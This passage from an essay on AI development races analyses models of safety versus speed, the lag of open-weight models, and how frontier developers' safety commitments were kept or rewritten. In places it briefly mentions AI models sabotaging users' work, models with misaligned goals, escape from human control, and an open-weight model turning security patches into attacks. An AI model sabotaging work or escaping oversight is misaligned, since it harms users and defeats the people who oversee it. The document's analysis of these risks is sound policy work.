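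A firm can also gain by committing to a slower, safer approach, if its rivals believe it. Take the two firms with plentiful resources, each putting 20 percent into speed. If one commits to 10 percent, the other does best by dropping to about 15 percent, partly because it needs less speed to compete and partly because losing to a careful firm is less dangerous. The chance of disaster falls from 20 to 13 percent, and the expected payoff rises from 20 to 22 for the firm that committed and from 20 to 38 for its rival.

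But once the rival has slowed, the committed firm could raise its payoff from 22 to 27 by returning to 18 percent. So the promise is worth making only if something stops the firm from breaking it later. Rivals may also respond much less than this, as they do in Gan's model.

### How safe would a single developer be?

For a single firm, the formula gives x = 0. If the firm has no rivals and waiting does it no harm, it can take as long as safety requires. This is the best argument for concentration, and it assumes only that the firm wants to survive, not that it is unusually virtuous.

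A real monopolist would still take risks, because waiting costs money. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that a monopolist keeps developing until the proportional gain in profit from further progress falls to the hazard. If another month of progress would raise profits by 3 percent and the hazard is 2 percent a month, the monopolist continues. It also ignores the harm to everyone else, so it may stop much later than would be best for the public.

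Competition may not push development much further than a monopolist would. If two rivals can see each other stop, and stopping is permanent, each knows that if it stops, the other will soon stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the more advanced firm then stops between the monopolist's stopping point and an upper limit. In several examples, these two points are close together. They are the same if a rival's progress cuts a firm's profit by the same percentage however advanced the firm is. The upper limit also holds with more than two firms.

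This weakens the case for mergers, since some of the danger from having several developers may come from secrecy rather than their number. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that stopping is permanent. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, developers can start again after stopping, and racing remains possible even if everyone sees everything.

### The case for several developers

Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he objects to a handful of private companies deciding who can work at the frontier, what they can research and how much the public can see. He argues that good intentions don't amount to a system of governance.

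The worry is much more serious if AI can do most human work. A company that alone controlled such a system could decide who could use it and on what terms. If employers and governments no longer needed most people's labour, those people would lose much of the bargaining power that now protects them. If there were a rival developer, customers and governments could use its system instead.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues measure the danger of doom, so their result doesn't address this argument. They would presumably count a firm as safe if it built AGI without a catastrophe and then used it to dominate a country. Someone who thinks lasting domination is nearly as bad as doom could accept their whole analysis and still oppose mergers.

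Konwinski also argues that safety depends on correcting errors, which requires capable people who can challenge a developer's assumptions. He gives the example of an Anthropic policy that let the company silently degrade a model's answers when users seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. The episode shows that outside criticism can work when critics know about the problem, but many safety failures would be inside the company, where outsiders may not see them.

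Rival developers are better placed than most outsiders to find such faults because they have the expertise and may win customers by exposing a competitor's mistake. But they have less reason to expose a weakness their own models share.

#### When one failure is enough

Relying on one developer also creates a single point of failure. Suppose each developer has a 10 percent chance of missing a serious flaw in its model. With one developer, there is a 10 percent chance that the only model in use is flawed. With five developers whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one model is flawed rises to 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵), but the chance that all five are flawed falls to 1 in 100,000.

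If a single flawed model can cause a catastrophe, five developers are about four times as dangerous as one. If the sound models can catch or contain the flawed one, five are far safer. The race models assume that one failure is enough. That seems right for a model that helps someone start a pandemic. It seems less convincing for a model that slowly sabotages its users' work, since rival models might detect the damage before it became irreversible. (Real developers' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because they train similar systems in similar ways.)

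#### When nobody wins outright

*AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) also questions the assumption of a single winner, arguing that it is misleading even if progress is rapid. If several firms reach AGI at around the same time and share the market, being first is worth less, so they have less reason to cut safety. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent when arrival dates have half as much influence on which firm leads the market.

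The number of developers may matter less than whether a lead lasts. Several developers who keep overtaking each other could race less intensely than two who both expect the first success to decide who wins.

### How close developers are now

The leading developers' public models have similar test scores. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis as of 23 October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each had 53. Moonshot had promised to release Kimi as an open-weight model, which anybody can download, run and modify.

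Such rankings change quickly. By 4 December, Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Time lags are easier to interpret. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models have already reached. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

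The lag is longer for some of the most dangerous skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public data and by eight to ten months on those with private data. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger.

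#### What the gaps mean for stability

When the gaps between developers are small, a careful developer has little time to slow down before others catch up. Suppose the leading closed developers paused for six months while Moonshot, starting 93 days behind, continued at its usual pace. Moonshot would catch up after about three months and be about three months ahead when the pause ended. It might progress more slowly without the leaders' models to learn from, but a pause limited to today's leaders would still be fragile.

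Close races can also reward small amounts of risk-taking. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, where any lead at the end won the whole prize, the winners tended to choose unsafe development more often than the losers. But small gaps between developers also make it less likely that one will dominate, and a developer that knows it will be overtaken within months has less to gain from being first.

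A large lead gives the leader room to be careful, but it becomes dangerous if it helps the leader extend it further, for example because the leader spends its profits on more chips. RAND has modelled two competing economies to find the conditions under which economic feedback turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting constraint on the rival. It warns that governments can overreact to leads that would have faded, or miss the conditions that make a lead permanent.

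A steady lead of a few months is probably more stable than a tie or a runaway lead. The leader has time for some extra testing, and rivals remain close enough to take its customers if it abuses its position. But this holds only while the lead isn't growing, so regulators need to track how the lead is changing as well as its size.

### Ways to keep several developers without a race

#### A public developer

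A government could fund a developer that puts safety ahead of speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can improve outcomes because the careful developer might win and because its presence can make private firms more cautious. The Harris School says Switzerland is advancing a similar model.

In this model, a public developer reduces the risk more by replacing a private firm than by joining the race as an extra competitor. Suppose it has the same resources as a private firm and puts only 10 percent of them into speed. If it joins the simplified race with two private firms and plentiful resources, those firms raise the share of resources they put into speed from 20 to 22 percent, and the chance of disaster falls only from 20 to 19.8 percent. If it replaced one of them, the chance would fall to about 13 percent. Adding it to five private firms lowers the chance from 28.6 to 27.3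 percent. A government that wants to slow the race would therefore do better to convert or buy an existing developer than to add a new one, but this would also give the government a great deal of power.

Konwinski's proposal is closer to a shared laboratory. Public and philanthropic money would give researchers from many institutions frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. He concedes that even a well-funded research commons would not match the budgets of the largest companies. It would therefore be unlikely to win the race or change its speed much. But it could train independent researchers and find faults that companies miss, so it would be more useful as a check on developers than as a competitor.

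#### Shared research and open publication

Developers could share safety research while competing on everything else. A method that one company discovers would protect all of them, and publishing it would not necessarily help anyone build a more capable model. This seems worth doing, but it would not end the race. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as developers can move. Sharing capability research would more directly reduce the advantage of being first, but competition law may limit how closely rivals can cooperate.

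Publishing all capability findings immediately would do the most to discourage racing, because in Gan's model it removes the reason to race. Releasing a model's weights would do much less, because developers may release them months after the discovery and keep the methods secret.

Companies also have commercial reasons to release weights. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Releasing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines and help Moonshot compete with American companies. Releasing weights spreads power more widely, but it gives Moonshot no reason to slow down.

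Open weights also make misuse harder to prevent. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its successor GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Epoch AI puts the cost at about $1,000 per attack.

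Open weights let users keep their data private, adapt the model, and rely on a system that its maker can't withdraw, but they also carry what AISI, quoted in The Decoder, calls "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". For the most dangerous capabilities, a developer could get some of the benefit of openness by publishing its safety findings and giving outside researchers controlled access, without releasing the weights.

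#### Limits on mergers and computing power

Blocking mergers preserves several independent developers, but it doesn't slow them and may keep their number above the critical level. It makes most sense alongside a common rule on speed. Without such a rule, a regulator that blocks a merger between two leading developers accepts a more intense race in return for less concentrated power. The regulator should recognize this tradeoff, though it may be worth making.

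Limits on computing power could slow every developer without changing how many there are. But if a limit covers all of a company's computing, its effect on safety is uncertain. It should make firms more careful when there are more developers than the critical number, but when there are fewer, firms may cut safety work to protect their speed. A limit on capability research alone avoids this problem, because a firm can't get around it by taking computing power away from safety. But inspectors would have to distinguish capability research from safety research, which is hard because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

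## How well have past commitments held?

Frontier developers have been making formal safety commitments since 2023, long enough to compare some of their promises with what they did. They have kept many of the less demanding promises but have a worse record on those that threatened to slow them down, mostly because they rewrote those promises before they fell due.

### The White House commitments of 2023

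In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated audio and images, public reporting, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change.

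Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three of these, for example, covered the promise to protect model weights: whether a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

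The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better from the start. If so, the scores partly measure what the companies would have done without the commitments.

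Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met two of the three indicators. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34 percent, which is odd, since a company that offers a reward normally wants people to know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

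Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling audio and images, but half of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. That commitment contained four indicators, so a company could gain up to 13 percentage points by not making such models. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

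A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments either. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and publishing details of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. Actual security was probably better than 17 percent suggests. But if outsiders can't tell which companies have good security, the promise puts almost no pressure on those that have none. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to fulfil it. The 2026 White House accord goes some way towards this by providing for independent auditors.

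An earlier, simpler check had similar results. In July 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for *MIT Technology Review*, asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of technical steps such as adversarial testing and watermarking, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

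At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

This promise is easier to assess because it had a deadline and anyone can see whether a document exists. Ten of the sixteen companies were among the twelve whose frameworks METR compared in December 2025. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined the commitments after the summit. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were not on METR's list. xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It said it would finish the final version within three months, but took about six.

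At least one signatory still had not published a framework two years after the summit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, found in July 2026 that Z.ai had published none. The reviewers also urged Mistral to publish a full framework.

In Seoul, the companies also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below them. This commitment to pause is harder to keep than the one to publish a framework, and a company might later use its framework to qualify it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally by the time of the 2026 Index. These four include the three companies with the highest safety grades.

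### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's policy, which dates from September 2023, has the longest history of any frontier safety framework, and Anthropic has documented its changes unusually well.

The original policy organized its if-then promises into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic would pause if the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

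#### The exception and how it grew

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had an escape clause in a footnote. Williams and Freund explain that it let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version, in October 2024, so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic lowered them, it would also put significant effort into making the case to the US government for regulation.

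The first clause covers something like a wartime emergency. The second covers ordinary competition with a less careful rival, and it becomes easier to invoke as the number of rivals grows. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of reaching a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. A promise with this exception would probably have lapsed at about the time Anthropic needed to keep it.

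Anthropic also missed or weakened some smaller requirements. After the policy's first year, it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days later than the three-month interval allowed, and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. In the new version, Anthropic extended the interval to six months and acknowledged that it could not yet predict the margin with confidence. These lapses probably did little harm, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them, but it responded to both by changing the rule. In May 2025 it also amended its security standard for ASL-3, the level it was then preparing for, to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders.

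In February 2026 Anthropic removed a threshold that its models were close to crossing and that would have triggered a more demanding obligation. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February, two weeks before removing the threshold, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous one.

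#### Version 3.0

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards not ready | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| ASL-3 protections, already in place | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
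| Model able to replace an entry-level researcher | Affirmative case that risks are acceptable | Threshold removed |
| Model that doubles the pace of AI progress | Stronger safeguards required | Company pursues its own safety goals; industry should make a "strong argument" for safety |

The old escape clause meant that rivals' behaviour could already affect nearly everything in the policy. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones, whereas under the new version it begins with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is much of the time, because the strong safeguards would once have stayed in place and are now only recommendations.

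In return, Anthropic said it would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskier models it used only internally. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report if a decision to proceed relied partly on the argument that rivals' models already posed similar risks. Anthropic would also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and grade itself against them.

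The third addition was a promise to match rivals. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better, it will make a significant effort to reach the same standard, provided the cost is comparable. This fits the company's theory of a "race to the top", in which good practice spreads through competition. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this happens. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, and the spread of safety frameworks is some evidence for it, but it works best for practices that attract staff and cost little.

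#### The reasons for the change

Karnofsky expected the rewrite to upset people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he acknowledged that readers could easily have taken the old policy as Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast". He also emphasised how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and argued that Security Level 5, the highest on RAND's scale, was not currently possible. He wrote that sufficient government regulation "isn't looking likely".

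Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave *TIME* the competitive reason for easing its safety restrictions. He said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic also had an argument that doesn't depend on rivals. Crossing a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. Its judgments about Claude Opus 4.6 show why this was a serious problem. A strict promise can make a company's risk assessments less honest when the evidence is ambiguous and the company both interprets it and bears the consequences. But the same facts also support having somebody else make the judgment, which would have removed the incentive while keeping the promise.

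A pause had also become far more expensive. NineTwoThree, a software firm, compares the policy's history with Anthropic's valuation, which rose from about 4 billion dollars in September 2023 to 380 billion in February 2026. A delay that cost the company 5 percent of its value would have cost 200 million dollars in 2023 and 19 billion in 2026. NineTwoThree does not claim that the valuation caused the change in policy, and no public evidence shows that it did. Still, a promise that becomes 95 times as expensive to keep needs much stronger support than it did when the company made it.

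#### What the critics replied

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who sat on the Future of Life Institute's panel, said that companies across the industry had once promised to release new systems only with safety measures suited to those systems' abilities, but now planned to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

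Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argue that breaking the pause commitment would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Keeping it would have required a sacrifice, which would have been a credible signal that Anthropic believed the danger was real, and might have pushed others to act together. A Risk Report that concludes the risk is unacceptable but justifies deployment anyway is unlikely to get the same reaction. They also argue that if no company can safely slow down alone, as Anthropic reasons, it should be campaigning harder for rules that bind everyone.

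They nevertheless ended up more favourable than they began. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and the escape clause had made the promise conditional from the start. As they see it, Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and then use the exception, or drop it openly and offer more transparency. The second would have encouraged the company to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer the third, while noting that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies may copy the retreat without copying the transparency. (The verdict is theirs and not GovAI's as an institution.)

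The case against keeping a promise that nobody expects the company to honour is persuasive. But Anthropic had a fourth choice, which was to keep the pause commitment and let an outside body decide when a rival's conduct justified an exception. This would not have reduced the threat from competitors, but Anthropic would no longer have decided for itself whether that threat excused it from the commitment.

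#### Since version 3.0

Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026, which strengthened some commitments and weakened others. One gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Another required public Risk Reports to show where Anthropic had removed material, but it also ended, after less than five months, the rule that all regular-clearance staff could read the unredacted reports. Anthropic must now share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees and give other regular-clearance staff a version with minimal redactions. In early December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, of 8 July, as the latest.

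The new versions also redefined the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 referred to a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) compares the pace of progress with both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase in pace. If a normal year of progress is equivalent to scaling up a model ninefold, a year at twice the pace is equivalent to scaling it up 81-fold (9 × 9).

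In August Anthropic reported that the pace had risen by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Outsiders can't properly check this judgment because Anthropic has withheld some of the forecasts.

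Before 2026, a company that reached such a threshold without the required safeguards would have had to pause or invoke the exception. Version 3.4 requires neither. Anthropic's plans for this stage include keeping comprehensive logs of its critical AI development and having AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Anthropic thinks the situation calls for much stronger security, but this remains a recommendation to the industry.

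Twenty days later Anthropic slowed down anyway, postponing training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and the security of its weights (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

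The delay is evidence that a developer can slow down without being bound by a promise. It also suggests that investors may tolerate some caution, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. But the delay came after Anthropic had completed its share offering, when delaying probably cost the company less than it would have a month earlier. Anthropic also chose both the length of the delay and the standard for ending it, so there is no independent standard for judging whether it resumes too soon. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what test result would convince it.

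The same announcement shows how long Anthropic is willing to wait on its own. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposes for all developers.

### How other developers' promises changed

A year before Anthropic's rewrite, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already said that their safeguards could depend on what rivals did. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly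 acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's clause is the stricter of the two, and in one respect it is also stricter than Anthropic's old exception. It depends on a release, which everyone can see, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a belief that a rival was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI must also announce the change, which makes it harder to relax safeguards quietly.

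When several companies have such clauses, one careless release can lead them to relax their safeguards one after another. Each company may be right that its own change adds little risk, even though the changes together add a lot. Safeguards across the industry could then fall towards those of the least careful company without any company breaking its commitments.

Meta has published a framework with more detail about how it identifies risks, including provisions for losing control of a model, but the Future of Life Institute still counts it among the companies that weakened their promises to pause. The reviewers found that xAI had set thresholds but had no procedure connecting a breach to a decision about release. Without one, the thresholds can't delay a release, so xAI had less to weaken. The reviewers also criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its internal safety advisers,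 and said it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment over its executives' objections.

As compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, these companies and Anthropic published fuller frameworks. These cover more kinds of danger and describe more procedures, but they are not necessarily stricter, since some still lack numerical thresholds or an independent audit.

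Promises about military work have also held up poorly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic has kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Competition from reckless rivals seems a less convincing excuse for these reversals, because a company that refuses a defence contract loses revenue but can still develop frontier models.

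### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its Index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June. Each expert chose how much weight to give the indicators, and the Institute averaged the results. The grades use the American scale, on which a C is worth 2 points and a B 3 points.

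| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
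| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The last column covers preparations for AI that could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival. Six of the nine companies failed, and the panel called even the constructive efforts "entirely inadequate".

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is better at comparing companies than at showing whether they keep their promises. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the July 2025 edition and 2.66 a year later, after it had dropped the best-known promise in the industry. The higher score may be justified, since the company had also improved its disclosures and the grade covers everything from current harms to whistleblowing. But a company can make up for abandoning one demanding promise by doing well on several easier ones, and the average score doesn't show when this has happened.

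The panel could also be accused of bias. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Four companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer the survey, which may explain some of their low marks. Mistral objects that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. These are reasons to distrust small differences in the grades, but they cast much less doubt on the finding on pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing old and new policies.

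Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's AI Safety Index was already influencing discussions inside companies, and cited the growing number of companies that answer its survey. That shows companies care about their grades. It would be stronger evidence of the Index's influence if a company had restored a promise because of a bad grade.

### Which promises lasted

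Companies have most reliably kept the promises that served their own interests. All sixteen signatories of the White House commitments reported their models' capabilities, which helps them advertise. They had also promised to support efforts to help citizens understand the nature and limits of the technology, but none could show that it had done so.

Safeguards that already exist have also lasted. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections through the rewrite, even though it dropped stronger measures it had not yet built. Most of the work on the existing protections was already done, and removing a working safeguard would be harder to defend than failing to develop a new one. This is a reason for anyone who wants a commitment to last to get developers to build safeguards before they are strictly necessary.

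Commitments to publish regularly and meet short-term goals have a good but brief record. Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, as its policy required. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal was to match or beat everything that outside participants in its reward programme could find, and Anthropic tested the system against the results of programmes it had run between April and September. That goal was demanding and had a clear test, but another, which Anthropic met by April, was only to launch some ambitious security projects. Because Anthropic picks goals to be achievable and grades its own results, its success rate is weak evidence of whether it would meet a target it disliked.

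The promises that did not last required a developer to give up something large at an unknown future date: to stop training, to withstand attacks by a hostile state, or to turn down military customers. A company gives up little when it makes such a promise, but keeping it requires a larger sacrifice as the company grows. The sample is small, and Anthropic's documentation makes its retreats easier to see than those of more secretive companies. But four leading developers weakened the same kind of promise within a few years, which is hard to explain by the character of any one company.

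None of the four had to break its pause commitment openly, because each could change the text first. Anthropic's change followed its policy's own procedure. An auditor checking Anthropic's compliance with its policy on 25 February 2026 would have found no violation of the duty to pause, because Anthropic had removed that duty the day before. Better inspection alone would therefore not have preserved these commitments; someone also needed the power to refuse amendments.

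## Can a developer bind itself from within?

Four leading developers weakened their promises to pause by rewriting them, and nobody with the power to refuse the new text used it. A company can try to prevent this through its legal structure, by giving its directors a duty beyond profit or letting people who own no shares choose them. It can also sign away part of its future profits, or protect employees who report a broken promise. How well each measure works depends on who can enforce it and who can undo it.

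### A duty beyond profit

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public.

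This duty permits caution more than it requires it. Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that Delaware law doesn't let the duty's intended beneficiaries, including members of the public, sue the directors. Shareholders can sue if they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least 2 million dollars. At Anthropic's offering price of 83 dollars, that is about 24,100 shares, which a wealthy safety-minded investor could easily buy. But the investor would have to show that the directors failed to balance three interests that the law does not rank.

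A company can also give up public benefit corporation status fairly easily. Since 2020, Delaware has let a simple majority of shareholder votes turn a public benefit corporation into an ordinary company, if the board agrees and the charter doesn't require more. Anthropic itself thought the form insufficient. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that the form lets directors weigh the public interest but keeps them accountable only to shareholders.

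### The board that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI had a much stronger device in its nonprofit board. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest. The nonprofit's directors kept full control of the subsidiary and chose their own successors. Their mission was to build safe artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Few boards could have more legal freedom to put safety ahead of profit.

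On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

Fried and Reiter think the directors fired Altman at least partly because they worried he was commercialising products too hastily. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, prompted the decision. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a board would stop a dangerous model, but better evidence about whether a board can carry through a decision that its staff and investors hate. No court overruled the directors and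 no shareholder could outvote them, but the employees could walk out and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

A smaller decision might well survive. Few people would resign over a six-week delay to a release, whereas removing a popular chief executive gave hundreds of employees the same reason to leave on the same day. (They also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about 86 billion dollars.)

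### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. Because the parent was a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could object. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California attorney general's office, describes a year-and-a-half investigation and extensive negotiations.

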